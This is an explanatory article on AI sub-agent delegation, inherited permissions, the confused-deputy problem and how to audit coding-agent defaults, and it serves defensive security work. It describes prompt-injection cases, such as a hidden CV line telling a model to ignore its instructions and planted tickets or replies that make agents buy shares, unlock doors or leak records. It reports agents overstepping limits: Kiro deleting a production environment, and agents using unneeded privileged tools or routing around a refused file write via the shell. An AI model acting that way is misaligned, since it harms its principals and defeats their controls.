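# Delegation between AI agents: why sub-agents need their own mandates and limits

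## Agents, sub-agents and the authority they act with

Delegation between AI agents means that one agent hands work to another. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues) that acts through tools. It can search the web, read files, send mail or make payments, then use the result to choose its next step. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of its task. Engineers also call the sub-agent the child and its caller the parent. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Delegating work also raises the question of what rights the sub-agent should have, because it can do little without access to tools or data, and in many systems it gets whatever access its parent had.

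Suppose an employee has to organise a workshop for 20 people. She gives an orchestrator 6,000 euros and access to her mail, her files and a payment card. The orchestrator starts four sub-agents: one looks for venues, one books the venue, one orders the catering and one sends the invitations. The employee, who is the principal, has dealt with only one of these five agents, yet any of them may spend her money or write in her name.

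### Why the work is split

Using sub-agents saves space in an agent's context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at once. Forty venue websites would fill that window with floor plans and price lists that nobody needs again, but a sub-agent can read them in its own window and return a shortlist. *Create custom subagents*, from the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, recommends sub-agents for side tasks of this kind. Sub-agents can also save time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts three to five sub-agents at the same time, each of which uses several tools at once. Together these changes cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90%. Sub-agents can also specialise, since each can have its own instructions and tools and, for easy jobs, a cheaper model.

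It is harder to say how much the split improves the work. In the same article, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude models beat a single one by 90.2% on an internal test, using models that have since had several successors. But it also found that the amount of text processed explained 80% of the variation in scores on a separate browsing test, and that its multi-agent systems processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Some of the gain therefore came from processing more text. Tasks whose parts depend closely on one another gained less. Early versions of the system also sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query.

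Because a sub-agent has a separate context window, it starts with only what its parent writes down for it and whatever the system loads by default. If the employee told the orchestrator to ask her before paying any deposit, and the orchestrator leaves that out of the brief, the booking sub-agent does not receive the instruction and could spend money without her approval. Anthropic's engineers saw a harmless form of this problem when short, vague briefs led several sub-agents to run the same searches.

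### Identity, permission, authority and instruction

Identity refers to who is acting, for example the catering sub-agent rather than the employee. A permission is a right to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading one folder or charging one card. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a classic tutorial on computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the term by contrasting permission to read with permission to write.

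Authority is wider than permission because it covers everything an agent can bring about, whether through its own permissions or by getting others to act. The venue-research sub-agent may have no access to the card, but if the orchestrator pays whatever deposit the sub-agent recommends, the sub-agent can in effect spend money. A list of the sub-agent's permissions would not show this.

If the brief forbids the invitations sub-agent to use the card, the sub-agent will probably comply most of the time. But the instruction doesn't remove its permission to use the card, so if it tries to pay anyway, the payment goes through.

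*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates two checks that people often confuse: authentication, which establishes who sent a request, and authorization, which determines whether policy allows it. An agent can present a valid token (a digital credential that a service checks before carrying out a request) without being authorized to make that particular request for that particular person. The review recommends checking authorization at each tool use, including whose authority the agent is exercising, for what task and through which chain of hand-overs.

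In their review, Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers: human user, operator, orchestrator, sub-agents and tools. They call all five "principals", a wider use of the word than the one above. The operator, which is easy to forget, is the organisation that deploys the agent. It may prohibit something the employee asks for, and it may have connected tools that she has no right to use herself. The proper limits therefore depend only partly on her wishes.

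### Acting as the user and acting for the user

When a service receives a request from an agent, it links the request to an identity. Under impersonation, that identity is the user's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one credential for another, defines impersonation strictly: within the rights the token covers, nobody who receives it can tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative. The token typically names both, so the caterer's order can show that the catering sub-agent is acting for the employee.

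Impersonation is easy, and people did it long before there were AI agents. In an example from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, Alice lets Bob read a file. Bob wants Carol to see it too, but only Alice can grant access and she is away, so Bob shares his login with Carol. The software company Red Hat notes in a May 2026 post on its engineering blog that a developer can set up impersonation just by passing on the user's token, and that once agents call further agents, the audit trail shows only a single identity. An order of 200 lunches for 20 guests would then be recorded under the employee's name, whichever agent placed it.

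Red Hat also treats impersonation as inheriting all the user's permissions, but the standard by Jones and colleagues allows impersonation to be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. An agent that acts under its own name may still receive far more permissions than it needs. The name on the request and the breadth of the grant are therefore separate choices, and getting the name right doesn't narrow the grant. Separate names would show afterwards which sub-agent emptied the card, but they wouldn't have stopped it.

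### The confused deputy

The best-known account of a program misusing rights it properly holds is Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. It concerns Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and Hardy describes the story as nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on which language features people used to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in its home directory. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user who learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system opened it,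 and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there too. It could reject (SYSX)BILL by name, but other files were also sensitive, and each new one would require another change to the compiler. Tymshare did let a program declare whether it was using the user's authority or its own, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. At Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

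"The Confused Deputy" argues that the compiler's debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler extra write permission for an unrelated purpose. This is the part of the story most relevant to agents. Once an orchestrator has a payment card for a venue deposit, it can spend money while handling any email, including those unrelated to the deposit.

Security engineers call the underlying arrangement ambient authority. A program names an object and an operation, and the system allows the request if any permission the program holds covers it. The program cannot show which permission it is using, or for whom. The compiler had one authority from its user and another from its licence, and could not keep the two separate.

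Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not point the compiler at it. Hardy had a commercial interest, since his employer sold an operating system built on capabilities, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on that product. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) also rejects the common view that capabilities are formally equivalent to access lists, which are kept with each object and record who may use it.

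The older principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Had Tymshare allowed the compiler to write only to the statistics file, and not to the whole directory, the billing records would have survived. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it does not make the deputy harder to mislead. A user could still have ruined the statistics by naming that file instead.

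### Instructions and data in one channel

Tymshare's compiler at least kept the two jobs in separate pieces of code, but a language model has no such separation. It receives the employee's request, the orchestrator's brief and the text of a venue's website as one run of words, and any of them can affect what it does next. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application, and the model follows it.

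The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it by writing queries that fix in advance which part is command and which part is data. David C argues that language models can't be made to separate the two in this way, because they only predict the next piece of text. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

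That is an expert's judgement, not a proof, and he accepts that some measures, such as marking outside text as data, make attacks harder. But his advice holds even if "never" is too strong. As long as injection sometimes works, the designer has to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore prefers limits that sit outside the model and don't depend on how it interprets a text.

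Capabilities probably help less here than they would have at Tymshare. Hardy's remedy relies on the program using the right capability for each job, but an injected sentence can change which job the model does. An agent that properly holds separate capabilities for the mailbox and the card can still end up using either for a stranger, though it can't directly misuse a capability it doesn't hold.

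David C repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the workshop, the sub-agent that reads venue websites should have no more access to the employee's mail than the venues have. The rule is harder to apply to invitations. The sub-agent that handles them has to read the guests' replies and needs every guest's address to send reminders, but no guest is entitled to the other guests' addresses. Either two agents have to share the job or somebody has to accept a risk. Surapani and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general terms: an agent needs permission to read an inbox, but the inbox is also a source of hostile text, so a sound decision has to consider both who passed on the authority and where the text that prompted the action came from.

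### What the workshop requires

Least privilege gives a first sketch of what each sub-agent should have. None of the four needs everything that the employee gave the orchestrator.

| Sub-agent | What the job needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Venue research | Web search; the date, the city, the number of guests and a price range | Mail, files and the card |
| Venue booking | The terms of the chosen venue, a way to write to that venue, and a payment to it up to an agreed sum | The guest list, the rest of the mailbox, payments to anyone else |
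| Catering | The place and time, the number of guests, their dietary needs without their names, and a payment to one caterer | The mailbox, the files, the guests' addresses |
| Invitations | The names and addresses of 20 guests, the right to write to them and to read their replies | The card, other contacts, older mail |

The sketch leaves open how the 6,000 euros are split between venue and food, whether the booking sub-agent may start a helper of its own, and what happens to its right to make payments if the venue cancels. Somebody has to settle such points for every task. The general problem is what each agent should be able to do and who decides.

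The employee knows what she wants done, but not how the orchestrator will divide the work. The orchestrator divides it, but also reads text from strangers, who can trick it into misusing its authority. Her employer's administrators can set firm rules, but they have to write them before they know the task. If none of them decides what a sub-agent may do, the software's default applies. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation as of July 2026, a sub-agent whose definition omits the list of tools inherits all of them.

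## Checking what a sub-agent inherits

An audit of a sub-agent compares what its job needs with what it can do. The needs of the workshop's venue-research sub-agent are fairly clear: web search and a few facts about the event. Finding out what it can do takes longer, because its permissions may come from its own definition, the orchestrator, session-wide settings, or the user account that all the agents share on one computer.

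For each sub-agent, the auditor should list:

- the tools it can call, including those of connected services such as mail
- the files it can read or change, and the network addresses it can reach
- the credentials it holds or can find
- its approval settings, which decide what it may do without asking a person
- the conversation and memory it starts with
- its right to start further agents

For each item, the list records the job's requirement, the configured permission and the result of an actual attempt. The attempt is necessary because a configured limit may not take effect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores any field name it doesn't recognise in a definition file, including a misspelled one, and reports no error. If an administrator types `disallowed_tools` instead of `disallowedTools`, the file will appear to take the card away from the catering sub-agent, but the sub-agent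 will still have it.

### What a fresh context changes

Most sub-agents start with a fresh context window, which does not in itself restrict what they can do. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its developer kit for building agents, lists what a new sub-agent receives: its own standing instructions, the parent's brief, the project's instruction file and the definitions of its tools. It doesn't receive the parent's conversation, the parent's tool results or the parent's own instructions.

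The venue-research sub-agent therefore starts with no information about who the guests are, but its separate context doesn't limit what it can do. If it has a tool for reading files, it can open the guest list. If it has the payment tool, the tool's definition is in its context too, and it can charge the card.

Some sub-agents inherit their parent's context instead of starting fresh. In Claude Code, a fork is a sub-agent that gets a copy of the whole conversation so far and the parent's exact set of tools. Since version 2.1.302, the model can start forks on its own unless someone turns the feature off. A fork of the orchestrator would know everything the employee had told the orchestrator, and could use her mail, files and card.

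### The inheritance experiment

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested whether sub-agents get less authority than their parent agents. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs. They argue that coding agents now do much of an operating system's work without its protections. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and judged that 65 had no counterpart in agents. Their thirteen experiments, published in October 2026, cover three terminal-based agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

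Each run took place in a fresh container, a sealed-off environment on the test machine, with no internet access. The inheritance test replaced the model with a script that issued the product's own tool calls. If a real model doesn't write a forbidden file, either the software stopped it or the model never tried. The script always issues the call, so the outcome depends on the harness, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls.

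Each test checked whether a parent agent and its child could write a file outside the workspace, the folder in which the agent is supposed to stay. The tests covered three products in three permission modes: the default, one for accepting edits and one that bypasses permission checks. Each of the nine combinations had five runs. In all 45 runs, the child could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

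So every child had exactly the same permissions as its parent. It is somewhat reassuring that none gained extra permissions, but a parent that hands over only part of a job could usually hand over less authority with it.

Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, so Li and colleagues claim only that they saw no exception. A scripted run has no model that could behave differently next time, so I would worry less about the small number of runs than about the scope.

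The test covered only one permission, writing outside a folder, and access to a mailbox or a payment tool might behave differently. The results are also specific to Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0.

The restrictions a sub-agent inherits also vary in strength between products. In the default and edit modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox that the operating system enforces, while Claude Code asks the user for approval. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks access outside the workspace even in bypass mode. But in all three products, a shell command (text the agent passes to the operating system to run) reached outside the workspace in bypass mode.

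### Documented defaults

The experiment shows that sub-agents match their parent agents in one respect. The developers' documentation is the place to start checking the others, and Anthropic's is unusually detailed.

In Anthropic's kit, as in Claude Code, a sub-agent whose definition lists no tools inherits the orchestrator's. As of November 2026, Anthropic narrows the inherited set with two filters. One removes a handful of tools from every sub-agent. The other applies to sub-agents that run in the background, as they do by default, and leaves them about twenty built-in tools, including those for reading and writing files, running shell commands and fetching web pages. Tools from connected services generally pass through both filters. If the orchestrator has access to the employee's mail and card through such services, all four sub-agents do too.

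The first filter also removes the tool for asking the user questions. So by default the booking sub-agent inherits the means to pay a deposit but can't ask the employee which of two dates she prefers. It can still trigger a permission prompt, which Claude Code shows in her main session.

Approval modes follow a separate rule. In Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode, the agent can change files in its working folder without asking. In `auto` mode, a second model reviews actions and allows or blocks them, while `bypassPermissions` mode allows nearly everything. In the more cautious `plan` mode, the agent explores and proposes changes but needs approval to edit files. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, all four modes pass from the main session to its sub-agents and override the mode set in a sub-agent's definition. The sub-agent's own setting counts only when the main session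 is in the default mode or in a mode that refuses anything it would otherwise ask about. Even then, a sub-agent's definition can't switch on `bypassPermissions`.

Inheriting `plan` mode is a sensible protection, because otherwise the orchestrator could avoid review by handing the edits to a sub-agent. But the same rule works against the employee when the mode is `bypassPermissions`. If she turns off prompts because she is tired of approving changes to the guest list, she also turns them off for the sub-agent that pays the caterer. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may be less constrained than the main agent. Explicit deny rules still apply in that mode, but a deny rule in the session's settings also binds the orchestrator. To keep the card from only one sub-agent, she has to leave it off that sub-agent's list of tools.

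In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed only `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` and `auto` as modes that sub-agents inherit. The documented rule had changed by November, though the behaviour itself may not have.

Anthropic's defaults allow up to three layers of sub-agents below the main agent and up to 20 sub-agents running at once. They don't limit how many sub-agents a session may start in total or how much it may spend on running the models. A cap on model spending would not protect the 6,000 euros on the employee's card.

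Other products are designed quite differently. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) is based on the source code of eleven coding agents in their July 2026 versions, including a circulating snapshot of Claude Code, which is not open source. Aider, which is open source, has no sub-agents by design, so there is nothing to inherit, while Claude Code lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents. The safety controls range from simple limits on cost and steps in Mini-SWE-Agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code, to Codex CLI's combination of policy rules, a model that reviews approvals and an operating-system sandbox.

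An assumption about inheritance in one product therefore shouldn't be applied to another. Inheritance may also vary within a single product. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source agent, can run Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI as interchangeable engines, and changing the engine could presumably change what a sub-agent inherits.

| What the child gets | Product and date | Default | Source |
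|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, if the definition lists none | Claude Code and Anthropic's kit, November 2026 | Every tool available to sub-agents | Anthropic |
| Approval mode | Anthropic's kit, November 2026 | The parent's `plan`, `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions` | Anthropic |
| Approval mode | Anthropic's kit, May 2026 | The parent's `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions` | Anthropic |
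| Conversation | Claude Code, November 2026 | None of it, except that a fork copies all of it | Anthropic |
| Right to start further agents | Claude Code, November 2026 | Yes, down to three layers below the main agent | Anthropic |
| Number of sub-agents | Claude Code, November 2026 | 20 at once, no limit on the total | Anthropic |
| Spending on model use | Anthropic's kit, November 2026 | No limit | Anthropic |
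| Writing outside the workspace | Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, October 2026 | Whatever the parent can do | Li and colleagues |
| Sub-agents of any kind | Aider, July 2026 | None | Barbaste and colleagues |

### Testing each item

The tests should use harmless stand-ins, such as a marker file, a made-up key or a card in the payment provider's test mode. A script that issues the tool calls gives the clearest result. Asking the real sub-agent to try is easier, but a sub-agent that doesn't take an action may still be able to. Li and colleagues gave all three products the same model and a task that involved fetching a page from an internal server. Codex CLI's agent reached the server in all five runs. Claude Code's agent never tried in its five runs, although a scripted shell command had reached the server from Claude Code too. An auditor who saw only those runs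 might have concluded that Claude Code blocked the connection.

**Tools.** The auditor should record the tools the running sub-agent actually has and compare them with its definition, since it may have more or fewer than the definition lists. A definition can also connect a child to services its parent doesn't have, so checking the parent's list isn't enough. Giving a Claude Code sub-agent a persistent memory automatically enables tools for reading, writing and editing files, even if its job is only to read. The test is to call one tool the child should have and one it shouldn't. For venue research, a web search should succeed and a one-euro charge to the test card should fail.

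**Files and network.** An agent that is refused a write through one tool may still be able to write to the folder another way. Li and colleagues tried the same write through the file tool, through the shell, through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) and through a path that climbs out of the folder. With a real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Anthropic describes a similar gap in its own rules. A rule against editing a folder stops the file tools and common shell commands, but a script that opens the files itself can still write there. Network access also needs testing by each route, because the built-in fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which server they contact, and the shell doesn't.

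**Credentials.** A sub-agent may be able to find a key that nobody gave it. Programs often keep keys in environment variables, which are settings a process carries while it runs. In all three products, Li and colleagues found that one process could read the variables of another process run by the same user. When they asked a real model to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. They attribute the difference to the model's behaviour, because no harness blocked the read. To repeat the test, the auditor puts a made-up key in the orchestrator's environment before starting the orchestrator, then asks the catering sub-agent to find the key.

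**Approval settings.** The auditor should put the orchestrator in each mode that people use, give the child a stricter one, and have the child try something that ought to need consent. It also helps to answer a permission prompt and check which agents the answer covers. In Claude Code, if the employee approves a background sub-agent's request for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies her answer to the whole session, including the main conversation. Permission to write to one caterer could thus spread to agents that have no reason to contact caterers. The kit's `allowed_tools` option is easy to misunderstand. It approves the listed tools in advance but doesn't remove the others, so in bypass mode an agent whose list contains only the reading tool can still write files and run commands.

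**Conversation and memory.** To see what reaches the child, the auditor plants a code word in the orchestrator's conversation and a different one in each memory or instruction file. The auditor then asks the child for the code words before it has used any tool, since otherwise it could look them up. Deleting a note may not remove every copy. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the text of a deleted note remained in the session's record.

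**Starting further agents.** Li and colleagues say that agents don't limit the depth of sub-agents, whereas Anthropic documents the three-layer default for Claude Code. Anthropic's specific figure for its own product is more credible than the general statement, but it is easy to test by having the child start a child of its own, which starts another, until the program blocks the next one. The auditor should also check which kinds of agent the child can start. Claude Code ignores any list of permitted kinds in a sub-agent's definition, so a booking sub-agent whose definition allows it to start only a price checker can start other kinds too.

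The test results also need checking. Li and colleagues describe several of their tests that at first gave false results. In one, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the product had rejected. In another, they found no traces of a web page after the task because the fetching tool had blocked the request to the server, so no page had arrived. They corrected both before publishing. For the workshop, this means checking the test card's transactions and the mail server's outbox instead of relying on the sub-agent's report, and confirming that each forbidden action was attempted.

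An audit also goes out of date. Claude Code detects an edited definition within seconds and uses it for the next sub-agent, and in bypass mode all three products in the experiments could rewrite their own settings files. Between April and July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues had to revise three of their general observations substantially because the products had changed. The auditor should record the version number beside each result and repeat the tests after every product update or change to a definition.

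## How permissions escalate from one agent to another

Suppose an audit of the workshop finds that every sub-agent can use the payment card and that the orchestrator acts on whatever its sub-agents report. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but money or data can leave by three routes.

A sub-agent may have more permissions than its task needs. The invitations sub-agent has access to the payment card only because it inherited all the orchestrator's tools. When one guest's reply includes an instruction to refund a train ticket, the sub-agent pays the refund with the card. It could also make an unauthorized payment by mistake.

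A sub-agent that lacks a permission may also get another agent to use that permission for it. Even without the card, the venue-research sub-agent can trigger a payment if a venue's website contains an instruction to recommend a deposit and the orchestrator pays it. The sub-agent can also send the request to the booking sub-agent. In either case, agents can spend the employee's money because of an instruction on a website, even though each agent uses only its own permissions.

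Finally, a child may start with a copy of its parent's context. If the orchestrator has read an email with a planted instruction to send guest lists to an outside address, a child with a full copy receives that instruction without opening the email.

A child agent given too much access has permissions it doesn't need, while one that acts through another agent has authority beyond its own permissions. Inherited context changes neither the child's permissions nor its authority, but it gives the child an instruction to act on, so it does the most harm when the child already has too much access. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), which publishes lists of common software risks, includes "Identity and Privilege Abuse" in its top ten for agentic applications.

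### Holding more than the task needs

In computer security, privilege escalation usually means gaining access that the system's rules deny. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classic kinds: vertical escalation, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's rights, and horizontal escalation, in which one user reaches another user's resources. Attackers typically exploit a bug to do either.

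The invitations sub-agent that pays a stranger does neither. Its permissions are the same before and after the payment, and the payment service correctly accepts the charge under its rules. The mistake came earlier, when a default put the card on the sub-agent's list of tools. Fixing bugs will not remove this over-granting.

Ji and colleagues use a broader definition. For a user's request q, they take T_q to be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it, counting messages between agents as actions. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action outside T_q. By this definition the stray payment is escalation, even if the card's settings allow it. This comes closer to what the employee cares about, but nobody can look up T_q, which Ji and colleagues treat as something only an oracle could supply. A payment service that can check a charge against a list of permissions still has no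 ideal plan for the workshop to check it against.

Over-granting permissions matters even though it isn't strictly escalation. The excess permissions determine how much could be lost, and their misuse is hard to notice because it appears in the log as an authorized agent using an authorized tool.

Agents also use permissions they don't need when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a less privileged tool was enough. Most still used more privileged tools at a noticeable rate, which rose substantially after a tool had failed. If the caterer's order form returns an error, for example, the catering sub-agent might turn to a general payment tool it was never supposed to need. These results count against the assumption Ji and colleagues make for their defence, that agents exceed their needs only when hostile input prompts them.

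Agents misuse their privileges much more often when they are exposed to hostile text. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models by combining each of 100 harmless requests with five injected texts, which made 500 attacks per model in each of two working modes. Agents that decided one step at a time misused their privileges in 90.55% of cases on average, compared with 79.05% for agents that first wrote a plan. Planning reduced misuse for most of the models, but not for DeepSeek-V3.

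The attacks were carefully crafted, so the percentages apply only once a skilled attacker has got a text in front of the agent. They don't measure how often an ordinary mailbox would cause trouble. The more capable models tended to do worse, supposedly because they follow complicated instructions better, but four models are too few to settle that. One of the four, GPT-5, now has several successors.

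### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays what employees told the Financial Times. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve a problem without intervention. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

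The newspaper article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that, according to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

Amazon publicly rejected the story in February 2026. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes an explanation that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees described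 a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

The two sides disagree about who or what to blame, but on either account an agent was working with someone's overly broad permissions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. That makes the missing second approval more important, because it would have caught the engineer as well as the agent.

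In this case, a person gave an agent its permissions, and neither account mentions any sub-agents. The outage is direct evidence about over-granting but only indirect evidence about delegation between agents. But an orchestrator repeats this arrangement when it passes all its tools to a sub-agent, usually with no person monitoring it.

### Getting another agent to act

A confused deputy problem can arise between agents without any bug in the permission system. An agent that lacks a permission only has to write something that an agent with that permission will act on.

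The message can travel from child to parent. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a demonstration by Unit 42, a security research group, in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The research agent hid instructions in its reply. The financial assistant then bought ten shares without authorization, while the user saw only a news summary.

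Kolhe, who works at the identity company Okta, later says the research agent in this attack had inherited access to the tool for buying shares. But in the account of the attack, the parent made the trade. Taking tools away from the research agent would therefore have changed nothing, because it used only its right to reply. The orchestrator in the workshop likewise needs a limit on what a sub-agent's report can trigger, such as requiring the employee to approve any deposit that a shortlist recommends.

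Permissions can also escalate through messages between peer agents. Ji and colleagues built a household system in which a search agent could only search the web and a smart-lock agent could open the front door. The search agent came from a third party, with malicious instructions that the user couldn't see. It asked the other agents to unlock the door, and the lock agent did. Text in a web page could make a search agent with harmless instructions do the same. The researchers reproduced the attack in two other frameworks, one of which uses direct messages instead of broadcasts.

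Every permission check in that house would have passed, because the search agent was allowed to send messages and the lock agent was allowed to open the door. The failure was at the boundary between the web and the front door, which no single permission described.

Agents can also influence each other through files. Kolhe describes a September 2025 finding by the researcher Johann Rehberger about coding agents that share a code folder. One agent, misled by injected text, could rewrite another's configuration file, and the second agent would then run the attacker's code. Permission to edit a shared folder can therefore give an agent authority over every agent whose settings are in it. If the catering sub-agent can edit the folder that holds the other sub-agents' definitions, it can rewrite the instructions of the one that pays the venue.

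### How readily agents obey one another

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) measured how models respond when a harmful request comes from another agent. They tried to get each of 18 models available in July 2025 to install malicious software on a test machine. In one setting, the user made the request directly. In another, the request was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved. In the third, one agent read the document and gave instructions to a second agent, which had access to the command line.

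All eighteen models carried out the request when another agent passed it on, compared with seventeen when the request was direct and fifteen when it was in a document. Llama 4 resisted both the direct request and the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document.

Lupinacci and colleagues used six versions of the request, with up to three runs each, and counted a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded. With a threshold this low, the models may have differed more than "all eighteen" suggests. But the most effective version worked on every model in the two-agent setting, so the result doesn't rest on a few lucky runs.

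A bigger problem is that the experiment can't separate trust in another agent from obedience to an assigned role or lack of context. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but they had set up the second agent solely to execute the instructions it received. It also got the bare command, without the suspicious text around it that might have revealed the attack. The distinction may not matter much for the workshop, since a booking sub-agent instructed to pay whatever the orchestrator tells it to pay has all three weaknesses.

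In a follow-up test with three of the models, Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the open command line with a tool that was only supposed to check a network connection. The attack still worked on a single agent. In the two-agent setting it failed for all three models, because the second agent took the address it needed from the message and ignored the rest. But when the tool wrapped a program that could start other programs, the attack again succeeded against all three models. Giving an agent a tool meant for one task therefore helps only if the tool's options are limited too. For example, if the catering sub-agent's payment tool accepts any account number, the sub-agent can still pay anyone.

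### ServiceNow's agent discovery

ServiceNow sells software for handling workplace requests, and its Now Assist agents can find and enlist one another. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed in 2025 how the default settings let this go wrong. AppOmni explains that agents published to the same channel automatically join the same team and can discover one another. If one of them can't complete a task, a coordinating component looks for another agent on the team that can.

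In Costello's test, a low-privileged user could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. The user planted text in their own ticket. When an administrator later had an agent process the ticket, the text led that agent to enlist a second agent, which could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator's role or sent records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

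By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction. In this case, the agents got their permissions from the administrator and passed only the task to one another. No agent exceeded its own permissions, but there was still escalation in the strict sense between the two people, because one of them read a ticket that the access rules had closed to them.

AppOmni says ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Costello calls the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of agent products, classifies the finding as "risk research, not an incident report".

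Costello's attacks worked only where tools ran without a person's approval. He advises requiring approval for powerful tools and splitting agents into small teams, each limited to one task. In the workshop, that would mean the agent that reads guests' replies couldn't reach the one that pays the venue.

### Inheriting the parent's context

In *When Child Inherits* (May 2026), Cai, Zhang and Hei assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent and study how far the damage can spread to the agents it starts. Most work on prompt injection stops at the first compromise.

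Their model is a tree with the main agent as its root. Every sub-agent has exactly one parent, and any agent with the right to start others can add a branch. Each sub-agent has a role, and each role has a set of resources it needs. A sub-agent's memory mode determines whether it starts with all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none.

From this they derive three conditions for a secure system. A child agent's memory must stay within its memory mode. Its access must stay within what its role needs. Only its parent or the main agent may stop it, unless someone has explicitly authorized another agent.

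The researchers examined three open-source frameworks, focusing on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and comparing it with Hermes and Agent Zero. They found violations of all three conditions in OpenClaw.

If an agent copies its entire memory to each sub-agent it starts, any injected text in that memory is copied too. The same thing happens when a sub-agent starts sub-agents of its own. One contaminated email to the orchestrator can therefore reach every agent that later descends from the orchestrator, without any further action by the attacker.

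The copy also doesn't update when the original changes. If the orchestrator removes the planted text an hour later, a sub-agent that is already running still has it. Legitimate corrections can also fail to reach a running sub-agent. If the employee tells the orchestrator to strike a name off the guest list, an invitations sub-agent already at work may still write to that person.

The argument applies only when the child gets a full copy of the parent's context. A child that starts from a short brief receives the planted text only if the parent includes it. In Claude Code, for instance, the argument applies to forks, which copy the whole conversation, but not to ordinary sub-agents. Even a child that receives the planted text may not obey it. Where the text sits seems to matter a good deal, since *When Context Gets Root* (2026) found much weaker resistance once planted text had become a sub-agent's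 standing instructions.

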